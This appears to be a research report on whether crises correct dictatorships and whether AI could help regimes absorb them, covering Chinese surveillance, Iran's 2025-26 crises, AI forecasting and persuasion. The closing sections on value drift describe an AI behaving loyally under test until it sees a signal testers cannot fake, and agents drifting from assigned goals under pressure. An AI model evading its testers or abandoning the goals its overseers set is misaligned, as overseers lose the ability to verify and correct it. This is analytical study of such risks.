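Historians know how each crisis ended, which can make a reasonable decision look foolish. Treisman tries to allow for this by not counting a sensible gamble as a mistake just because it failed. This rule is hard to apply fairly. Under his instructions, coders can count either too much or too little repression as a mistake, and either too many or too few concessions, and one episode can contain opposite mistakes. If Deng Xiaoping had fallen in June 1989, a coder could have listed as mistakes both his letting crowds fill Tiananmen Square for seven weeks and the massacre.

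An assistant recoded 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing Treisman's results. The assistant and Treisman each attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes, and they gave the same answer for 12 episodes. But two people who each picked 12 at random would agree on about ten or eleven on average, so this check adds little. They differed more about particular mistakes. The assistant saw a major failure of domestic policy in seven episodes, Treisman in only two. He takes this as a sign that his coding was cautious. It could also mean that people who know a ruler fell will find more mistakes the more they look for them.

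He also argues that the finding is robust because about two-thirds of the rulers who made a mistake made at least two, so a critic could reject one or two in many cases without changing the result. This would be more reassuring if coding errors were independent, but hindsight could make all of a ruler's decisions look bad at once.

Warnings from before the event are better evidence. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged Louis-Philippe to give the vote to fifty or a hundred thousand more people. The king answered that he couldn't part with his majority, and he lost his throne almost immediately.

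The study also leaves out rulers who made mistakes and survived. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions, but the Communist Party stayed in power. If surviving rulers make serious mistakes about as often as those who fall, preventing mistakes would save fewer regimes than one might expect from the 74% figure. Treisman accepts that he studied only cases of democratisation, and he makes no general claim about causes.

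It is much safer to conclude only that most rulers whose countries became more democratic didn't want that to happen. This weaker claim depends on what the rulers intended, not on whether they chose badly. It is enough to make AI a concern, because an AI that helped such rulers get what they wanted would have prevented some of these transitions.

### How much delay AI could cause

Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year. Suppose also that a third of such transitions come from deliberate choice and two-thirds from mistakes. If AI prevents a share *m* of the transitions that come from mistakes, the rate of transitions falls to

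1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − *m*)

of its old level.

| Share of mistakes prevented (*m*) | Rate compared with before | Yearly chance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.3% | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8% | 125 years |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67% | 150 years |

If Treisman's 74% replaces the two-thirds, preventing nine mistakes in ten raises the average wait to about 150 years instead of 125.

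This delays a transition but doesn't rule it out, because rulers who never make a mistake can still choose to share power. As long as the yearly chance stays at 0.8%, a transition will almost certainly come eventually. But the chance that the country is still a dictatorship after a century rises from 13% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that AI would not prevent deliberate transitions, which is doubtful. Rulers often compromise because neither side can win, and a ruler with a decisive advantage in AI would have less reason to. If AI also prevented half of the deliberate transitions, the average wait would be about 214 years. A fixed-goal AI built to protect the dictatorship would try to prevent all of them, so transitions would happen only when it failed.

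The calculation also assumes that each transition depended on a single mistake. Suppose there were two, and the AI had an independent 90% chance of preventing each. If preventing either one would have saved the ruler, the AI has a 99% chance of saving him. If either mistake alone was enough to bring him down, the AI has to prevent both, and its chance falls to 81%.

The yearly risk also might not stay constant. It might keep falling as the AI improved, which is how MacAskill thinks a regime could become permanent, or it might rise if the regime's opponents had good AI too. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies mass movements, is looking at whether AI tools could help such movements find weak spots among a regime's allies, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

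### Foreign armies and recessions

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten study 70 cases from the twentieth century in which a foreign power removed a government. They find that this rarely produced democracy, even when the foreign power organised elections. It worked mainly in countries, such as Japan and Germany in 1945, that were already fairly rich, had few deep social divisions and had some experience of representative government.

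War in general also has a modest record of producing freer government. Treisman cites Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder's count of 38 democratisations that followed wars. The evidence suggested that the war had caused the reforms in only five cases, and it was ambiguous or dubious in 12.

So an AI that prevented defeats would block fewer democratisations than the post-war successes suggest. But the ones it did block might matter more than most, because regimes that start big wars of conquest tend to have some of the worst aims, and replacing those aims can save many lives outside the country as well.

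The evidence on economic crises is mixed. Mark Gasiorowski's *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change* (1995) finds that recessions made democracies more likely to break down but had no effect on transitions to democracy. High inflation made these transitions less likely from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and may have made them more likely in the late 1980s.

Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh's *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010), which covers 154 countries from 1963 to 2007, found instead that slower growth made a move towards democracy more likely in the short run, especially when bad weather caused the slowdown. A regime in political trouble can frighten investors and cause a recession, so simply comparing growth with regime change may confuse cause and effect. Burke and Leigh therefore looked at changes in growth caused by weather and commodity prices, which most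 governments can't control.

Their method gives better evidence about causes, but it mainly shows that a downturn affects when a regime changes. An AI that helped a government save for bad harvests could delay such a change. Whether it could prevent the change altogether depends on why people wanted it, since a food reserve would not satisfy people who want the right to vote.

### Why protest movements win less often

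Chenoweth's data cover campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that try to overthrow a regime rather than reform it. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak, without material aid from abroad. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s, as Harvard Magazine reports, but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Only 8% of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*.

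*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) counts 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46%. That figure averages good years with bad ones. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. Many campaigns to remove a leader don't demand democracy, so the two figures probably measure different things.

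The success rate of nonviolent campaigns may have fallen partly because more weak campaigns now start, which would lower the rate even if regimes were no stronger. There have been more nonviolent campaigns in the past 25 years than in the previous hundred, and phones make it easy to gather a crowd before anyone has built an organisation. Chenoweth considered whether the growing number of campaigns could explain the fall, but noted that armed campaigns had also become less successful even as they became rarer.

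Regimes have also learned to keep their security forces loyal. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on crowds who wanted Slobodan Milošević to leave, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Chenoweth says that autocrats now train their forces to resist such sympathy, purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt and borrow troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Fewer security forces now change sides. Rulers have thus been getting some of the benefit of an obedient army without replacing anyone with machines, and the 2% in the calculation above may be falling regardless of AI.

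Researchers also dispute the best-known claim in Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as armed ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found that some results were misreported and that others changed when the statistical model was adjusted in small, reasonable ways. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. Their findings don't directly challenge the fall in success since the 1990s, but they are a reason not to read too much into exact percentages.

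A successful campaign may also leave a regime's aims unchanged. Young protesters in Morocco in 2025 wanted better hospitals and schools, and did not ask to abolish the monarchy. In Madagascar that year, protests against the president ended in a military coup, and Chenoweth and Cebul thought it unclear whether the protesters would resist the new rulers if those rulers fixed the water and power supply.

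### When the next regime was worse

About half of all regime changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 were from one autocracy to another, according to data described by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). Treisman writes in Asterisk that in poorer countries, dictators' mistakes are more likely to lead to another dictator.

Russia got a freer government and then a more repressive one within eight months. In February 1917, after two and a half years of war, bread shortages brought crowds onto the streets of Petrograd. The city's soldiers joined them and the tsar abdicated. The new government promised elections and freed political prisoners, but it kept fighting the war. Lenin's Bolsheviks overthrew it in October. They won only about a quarter of the vote in the November elections, and when the new assembly met in January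 they closed it by force after a single session. The historian Nicolas Werth estimates that their secret police executed 10,000 to 15,000 people in the autumn of 1918 alone.

The First World War helped to cause both of Russia's 1917 revolutions. By the standard used here, the February Revolution was a correction and the October Revolution was a change for the worse. The difference was who took power. The Bolsheviks, who took it in October, were better organised than their rivals and promised immediate peace.

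In Iran, similarly, liberals, socialists, merchants and clerics all joined the protests that drove out the Shah in January 1979. They agreed that he should go, but not on what should follow. Ayatollah Khomeini had a network of mosques behind him and a clear plan, and by the end of the year Iran had a constitution that placed a senior cleric, the supreme leader, above the elected president and parliament. The new regime executed thousands of opponents in the early 1980s and thousands of prisoners in 1988. It also persecuted the Bahá'í religious minority. Iranians can now vote in elections with somewhat more choice than the Shah's single party offered, so strictly the case is mixed. But they can't vote out the supreme leader, and the killing was far worse than under the Shah.

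*Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, describes how protest coalitions often agree about what they oppose but not about what they want, which gives an army or another well-organised group a chance to take power. An AI that had kept the tsar or the Shah in power would have prevented the changes for the worse that followed their fall, along with any better ones that might have come instead.

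Lists of democratisations leave out crises that produced new dictatorships. Treisman's includes Russia in 1991–93 but not in 1917, Iran in 1941 and 1997 but not in 1979, and Germany in 1919 but not in 1933. Such lists also leave out mistakes that didn't bring democracy. About 200 of Treisman's 270 episodes of democratisation followed a mistake by an autocrat. That would be one in five mistakes if autocrats made 1,000 of similar seriousness over the same period, but only one in fifty if they made 10,000, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

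At a workshop in 2006, Chenoweth read arguments for civil resistance that relied on famous successes, such as Solidarity in Poland and the movement that ousted Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. Chenoweth thought of failures, such as Hungary in 1956 and Burma in 1988, and suspected that the successes were unusual. Chenoweth and Stephan then collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that more than half of the nonviolent ones had succeeded, so the successes were less unusual than Chenoweth had thought. A similar test of whether crises correct regimes' aims would have to include crises that regimes survived, such as North Korea's famine in the 1990s.

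## What AI has done so far for regimes under pressure

The AI that Finnveden and MacAskill describe doesn't exist yet, but police forces have used simpler AI long enough for researchers to study whether it reduces unrest. China's use of facial recognition is the best-measured case. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared what local police there bought with how much unrest followed.

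### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The study found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms among about three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It measured unrest using a database that extracts events from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the effect of the AI hard to measure. The places with the most unrest also buy the most AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests.

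Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to get around this. A storm can keep people at home or make it harder for police to move. The weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest, and unrest elsewhere in China on the same day helps to indicate when they are. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether conditions that favoured unrest produced less of it in prefectures that already had more police AI.

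They did. If *A* is a prefecture's stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average, then a one-standard-deviation improvement in the conditions for unrest raises unrest by about

0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

standard deviations. For *A* = 1 the result is 0.69, a quarter less than in an average prefecture. The reduction was larger where police had bought high-resolution cameras as well. Beraja and colleagues call it a half, though their coefficients imply about 60%. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference. AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, so it's less likely that well-run prefectures simply had both more technology and less unrest.

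The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. When cameras and AI are counted together, a larger stock is associated with more unrest in average conditions. The equipment predicts less unrest overall only when conditions are at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable than average. Police probably buy most where they expect trouble, which would explain this result but also means the study can't show that the equipment made these places calmer overall.

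The unrest was also minor compared with the crises this report covers. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and none came close to bringing down the party. Beraja and his co-authors say they don't think China's political stability is mainly due to AI. They also count unrest from news reports, so a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them.

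Two of their other findings matter more for the long run. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is a very small step towards ruling without human supporters. Firms that won police contracts after unrest wrote about 49% more software within two years, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. So a regime's efforts to suppress protest can fund better tools, which is the kind of cycle MacAskill's "escape velocity" depends on.

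### Digital repression in other countries

Comparisons between countries mostly measure older methods, such as blocking websites and monitoring social media. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships that survived from 2000 to 2017 used more digital repression on average than those that collapsed. This finding is open to the same doubt as the research Weber cites, since stronger regimes can afford more technology. They also found that regimes that increased digital repression tended to torture and kill more opponents, so the technology seems so far to have accompanied violence rather than replaced it.

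In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) found that Chinese county governments arrested more activists and spent less on public services once they had digital surveillance. This counts against the hopeful idea that a well-informed regime would make more concessions. Once a government knows who its opponents are, it can arrest a few of them and save the money it would otherwise have to spend on pleasing large groups of people.

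### Health codes and the end of zero-covid

China's zero-covid policy put far more people under automated control than police cameras had. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a shop or leave home. The system was AI only in a loose sense, because the codes mostly applied rules to travel records and test results, although large technology companies such as Alibaba built it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people whose codes turned red without clear explanation and who had no workable way to appeal.

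Officials in Henan province also used the codes against bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings in the spring of 2022, and depositors planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June many of them found their codes had turned red. The city's own investigators later counted 1,317 such depositors and punished five officials. In July about a thousand people protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the authorities announced they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

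The officials had excellent data on where the depositors were, but they could only delay the protest. People elsewhere in China learned that a public health tool could be used for political purposes. Repaying the depositors did more to end the dispute, and it didn't require the party to give up anything it regarded as basic.

The crisis in November was much larger. On the 24th a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, a city that had been under restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese believed that covid barriers had trapped the residents. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper so that there would be nothing to censor, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping and the party to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its zero-covid policy.

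The protests were only one reason for the reversal. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, infections were spreading faster than officials could trace them, and local governments were running short of money. But the protests made the restrictions harder to maintain, and the speed of the reversal suggests that this mattered.

By the definition used here, the party absorbed the crisis, because it gave up its best-known policy and kept its monopoly on power. Xi had begun a third term as party leader only a month earlier. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters while lifting the restrictions. The party also survived the Covid wave that followed, which spread through a population whose oldest members were often poorly vaccinated. Outside researchers' estimates of the deaths over the next two months range from about one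 to two million.

AI contributed little to this. A system with good forecasts might have recommended vaccinating the elderly and reopening slowly a year earlier. Following that advice would have saved many lives and left the party with even less to fear.

### Iran's year of crises

Iran has faced a harder test, because every kind of crisis discussed here came within nine months.

| Date | Event |
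|---|---|
| June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombs Iran for twelve days, killing senior commanders and damaging nuclear sites |
| September 2025 | United Nations sanctions return |
| December 2025 | The rial falls to a record low of around 1.4 million to the dollar, and shopkeepers in Tehran go on strike |
| January 2026 | Protests reach all 31 provinces; the government cuts off the internet, and its forces shoot into crowds |
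| 28 February 2026 | American and Israeli strikes kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| 8 March 2026 | Clerics choose his son Mojtaba to succeed him |
| November 2026 | A group of six men makes the main decisions, and Mojtaba has still not appeared in public |

Nobody knows how many people the security forces killed in January. The government's count was 3,117, including members of its own forces. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still checking thousands more. *Time* magazine quoted two officials of Iran's health ministry who thought as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian also write that the toll may have passed 30,000.

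The government had reason to report a low number. HRANA counted only the deaths it could verify one by one, so its figure is better treated as a minimum. The highest figures come from anonymous officials, and outsiders could not check them while the internet was down. Even the government's number would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protesters in decades.

### Cameras, shutdowns and gunfire

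Iran had spent years building up its surveillance. After the protests of 2022, which began when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who weren't covering their hair. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that it was also using drones for this, and facial recognition at the gate of a university in Tehran. Many women went on ignoring the dress code, and the cameras didn't stop people from joining the uprising when it came. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival instead to extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and militias brought in from abroad.

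Cutting off the internet probably helped more than the cameras did. A shutdown hides the crowds in one city from people in the next, so fewer of them reach their thresholds for joining in. It also hides the killing, but it deprives the government of information too, because people who are offline stop producing the messages that it analyzes with software. Anita Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, found this trade-off in Syria's civil war. The Syrian government killed more indiscriminately where it cut people off than where it left the internet on. The Iranian government seems to have made the same choice in January, giving up precision and relying on fear.

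Shutting down the internet and shooting people isn't always enough to keep a regime in power. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh did both in July 2024, and the United Nations estimates that as many as 1,400 people died. Then the army declined to keep shooting, and she fled the country on 5 August. Iran's forces kept obeying. The two cases differed mostly in whether the armed forces obeyed, and this is where the AI that Finnveden and his co-authors imagine would matter most, because it would guarantee the obedience that the Iranian government could only hope for.

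The cameras may even have harmed the regime. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to study the routines of the guards around Khamenei. When a state runs its surveillance through one network, an enemy who hacks that network has a chance to watch the state's rulers. *AGI and Lock-in* lists cybersecurity among the uncertainties that remain even for a dominant regime.

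### A leader nobody has seen

The succession was quick. According to official accounts, 59 of the 88 members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, met in March, and 49 voted for Mojtaba Khamenei. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, doubts this, partly because a video of the meeting released in November shows only about 30 clerics among many empty chairs. His doubts deserve some caution because he writes for the Middle East Forum, which is hostile to the Islamic Republic, but the official account has no independent confirmation either.

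Mojtaba hasn't appeared in public since. Officials say he is alive and staying hidden for his own safety. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that he issued a written message as recently as 26 November, though that doesn't prove he wrote it.

Observers disagree about what kind of regime this is. Formally, it has survived intact. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* points out that the constitution is still in force and that decisions of the Supreme National Security Council still need the leader's approval. The constitution also provides for a temporary council if the leader can't do his job, but nobody has announced one. When President Masoud Pezeshkian said in November that Iran should negotiate an end to its state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States, he presented this as Mojtaba's instruction.

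Others think the regime has become something different. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, religious and civilian figures making the decisions. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* now counts six men at the centre. Two are Pezeshkian and the foreign minister. The other four are current or former military commanders, most of them from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime. For the first time in decades the intelligence minister isn't a cleric. Some restaurants in Tehran serve French wine, and the daughters of some officials go out with their hair uncovered.

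The journalist Emmanuel Razavi goes further in Atlantico's *L’Iran fonctionne désormais sans son guide suprême et voilà qui gouverne réellement* (2026), describing a system in which the Guards control the administration and the economy and the clergy are secondary. He thinks the Guards are split into factions that unite whenever the regime's survival is at stake, and that they will not give up the bomb or their allied militias abroad.

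The regime also shows signs of weakness. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that Mojtaba missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July and didn't even send a written message. A system built around one man's religious authority may have trouble settling serious disputes in his absence. But predictions that the Islamic Republic was about to fall have been wrong many times, and it has now outlasted the man who led it for 36 years.

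The most convincing of these readings is that the regime has changed in kind without being corrected. Since March, Iran's leaders have given up some clerical supervision and some enforcement of the dress code but kept power. That suggests the men now in charge care more about the state and their place in it than about clerical rule. Less harassment of women is a real improvement. But most of these men belong to the side that carried out the January killings. Iranian voters can remove only two of the six, the president and the speaker of parliament, and have no more power over the other four than they had over Ali Khamenei.

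Iran therefore weakens the first premise, that crises correct regimes' basic aims, more than it supports the second, that AI could absorb such crises. The country went through defeat, currency collapse and mass protest in a single year, and the result so far is a somewhat different group of rulers with much the same hold on the country. AI had very little to do with that. The regime suppressed the uprising with rifles, so an AI would only need to be more reliable than Iran's existing forces to achieve the same result.

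Mojtaba's absence also raises a problem for ruler-directed AI. If such a system took orders only from him, whoever controlled access to him could issue orders in his name, and a perfectly obedient army would carry them out.

### Forecasting political events

An adaptive regime would have to see crises coming, and AI has become much better at forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

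Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute's human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and a live contest avoids the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026, and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

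These contests test predictions about whether something will happen, but a ruler more often needs to know what would happen if he, say, raised the price of bread by a tenth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best humans.

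Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a ruler. Suppose he asks how likely a riot is in a city if he sends in troops. The correct answer may be "very likely", because governments send troops to cities where they expect riots. That doesn't tell him whether the troops would make a riot more or less likely. The Chinese study used the weather to separate these two questions, and doing so for one technology took years of data.

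A small study of the war in Iran suggests where AI forecasts are weakest. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested several models at eleven points between 27 February and 6 March, giving them only the news available at each point. The war began after the models' training ended, so they couldn't have memorised what happened. The models reasoned well about oil, logistics and other material limits, and some predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were less consistent about unstable leadership and political signals. They initially predicted a quick end to the conflict, but moved towards longer scenarios as the news came in.

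Li and colleagues present this as a case study rather than a test with final scores, and newer models may do better. But an AI with these strengths would be more useful for preventing a fiscal collapse than for predicting whether a ruler's generals are about to desert him.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is the other ability that recent experiments have measured well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. For comparison, some participants chatted about something unrelated instead.

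The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

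The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not those claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones. A regime with a weak case could therefore still use such a system to persuade people.

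But the effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. After four and a half months, the AI no longer had any measurable effect on donations.

A lasting two-point change from one conversation of about fourteen minutes isn't trivial. A government could put the same AI on every phone and have it talk to people daily for years, while blocking anyone who argued back. Nobody has tested that, and the effects might build up or people might stop listening. In the threshold model of protest, a slight change in a few people can also decide whether a crowd grows, but the regime would need luck to change the right people.

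The experiments are weaker evidence about the opinions that matter most to an autocracy. The participants were British volunteers who could disagree without risk, and they discussed ordinary policies. An Iranian whose sister died in January might not be open to 37 factual claims about the government's achievements, roughly the number the AI made per conversation. She might also be afraid of the system and pretend it had convinced her. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuaders and participants were strangers, and that people who wouldn't sign up for such conversations may respond differently.

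### The distance to the AI that the argument assumes

Today's tools come closest to that AI in forecasting. The best bots clearly lost to professional forecasters at first, and little more than a year later they roughly matched them. But anyone can buy these forecasts, including a regime's opponents and foreign enemies, so they don't yet give rulers the private advantage that MacAskill's argument depends on.

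The gap between what the argument assumes and what AI has done so far is widest in the use of force. The argument assumes machines that can replace soldiers, police and officials and never refuse an order, but in Iran people fired the shots, and in China people beat the depositors, changed the codes and detained the protesters. Facial recognition helped some Chinese police forces work with fewer new recruits, but the remaining officers could still have refused orders.

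The argument also depends on one system, or many working together, noticing a problem, choosing a remedy and having the authority to carry it out. People choose the questions that the forecasting bots answer and the positions that the persuaders argue for. Iran's leaders knew without a better forecast that the rial was collapsing. They needed a remedy they were willing to accept, and the most obvious one, a deal with the United States to lift sanctions, would have required concessions on the nuclear programme that Khamenei had refused for years.

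Evidence about what AI does for police also arrives late. The data on Chinese unrest end in 2020, before chatbots were in general use, and *AI-tocracy* came out three years later. A comparable study of the systems police are buying in 2026 may not appear until about 2030.

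## Whether an AI would keep the aims fixed while it changed the means

An AI that ran a state for thirty years would meet new weapons, new slang and new kinds of protest. If it learned nothing from them, it would soon fail to absorb crises. The absorption argument therefore needs a system that can change its mind about almost anything except its purpose. In a thermostat, the lever that sets the target temperature is separate from the coil that senses the room's temperature, so the coil can respond to changes without moving the target. Nobody knows whether a capable AI's purpose would be similarly separate from the parts of it that learn.

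### Where an AI would keep its aims

*AGI and Lock-in* considers two possibilities. In the first, an AI's goal is separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. The AI could then learn any number of facts without changing the formula, and the regime would only have to protect the file that held it. Computers can already protect data very well. If a machine stores many copies of the same data and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies.

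People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that they also use to understand the world, rather than something stored separately. If AI works in the same way, a new experience could shift its values and leave it with different aims, even if the computer stored and processed everything correctly.

Even a separate goal has to refer to things in the world, and those things can change. Suppose the founders tell an AI to protect the leading role of the party. Eighty years later, machines do all the work that party members used to do, and membership is an honorary title. The AI then has to decide whether the party still leads. Finnveden and colleagues think that shifts in the meaning of such concepts could be an especially difficult source of drift.

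### Resets and retests

The same paper looks for ways an institution could keep its aims even if some of its AI systems lost theirs. It doesn't try to show that a single AI would never drift from its aims.

Their main remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original AI and start it up for very important or unfamiliar decisions. This copy has had no time to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know. Since a slanted briefing could sway it, the institution would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them argue.

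The institution would reset the AI systems that do everyday work to a tested state as often as possible. Some jobs, such as research, need long experience, so less experienced copies would supervise the AI researcher and approve each new design. The institution would also keep retesting its systems in simulated crises and use tools to inspect their internal computations. However, a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factorised.

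The last remedy is to avoid arguments that make the copies doubt the institution's principles or disagree in a way they can't resolve. If one came up, the institution could settle for a safe, second-best decision, then train a simple AI to recognise that argument and keep it away from the others. With all these options, *AGI and Lock-in* judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

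Consulting the original can prevent a regime from making useful reforms. Suppose Mao's party had built such an AI in 1975 and asked a fresh copy in 1980 whether households could farm for themselves. The copy would probably have called this a betrayal, and China would have lost one of the reforms that helped the party survive. The founders could have avoided this by telling the AI that only party rule mattered. But then they would have had to decide in 1975 which of their aims were really means, and Mao and Deng would not have agreed.

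### Nine votes

Random drift is the easiest kind to deal with, because a majority vote can outweigh it. Suppose nine copies judge a decision, and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted. The chance that exactly *k* of them have drifted is

C(9, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of nine. Adding this up for *k* from 5 to 9 gives a 0.09% chance that most of them have drifted.

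If there is also a 2% chance that something makes every copy drift together, such as a flaw in the original training or a document that all nine have read, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1%.

| Copies voting | Chance of a drifted majority, independent drift only | With a 2% shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 0.00002% | 2.0% |

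Adding more copies soon stops reducing the risk that a majority will drift. Over fifty such decisions, each with its own 2% chance of a shared cause of drift, the chance that a majority drifts at least once is about 65%. Without the shared cause, it would be about 4%. One bad decision needn't be permanent if the institution resets the copies afterwards, but a reset won't remove a flaw that was in the original.

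*AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point about hardware. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once, so the institution needs copies in other places. The equivalent for values would be to let AI systems of different designs vote. This helps only if the designs go wrong in different ways, and there is some evidence that today's designs often go wrong in the same ways.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had language models play people with assigned values in simulated conversations. Few of these characters changed their values during the conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% did so by the stricter of two measures. But in every model, the characters' final positions favoured security and survival over self-expression more than their assigned values did. Low drift would suit a regime that wants stable aims, but a bias shared by every model is a problem for one that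 relies on votes. The study measured drift from each character's first two conversations, so a character that misrepresented its assigned values from the start would have counted as stable. A regime that compared its AI only with the AI's own past behaviour would also miss errors that were there from the start.

### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, directly tested whether AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, keep the goals people give them. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0, meaning the agent invested as faithfully as it did without pressure,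 to 1, the most it could drift.

The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to cut emissions. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's training to be helpful and harmless, for example by describing pensioners who needed the money. A firmer instruction, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal, reduced drift in every model.

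A second test resembles a regime's temporary retreat, such as the legalisation of private trade by Lenin's party. The agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of chasing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few of the shares it already held. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying. An AI that had made a concession for ten years might likewise have more trouble withdrawing it than avoiding new ones.

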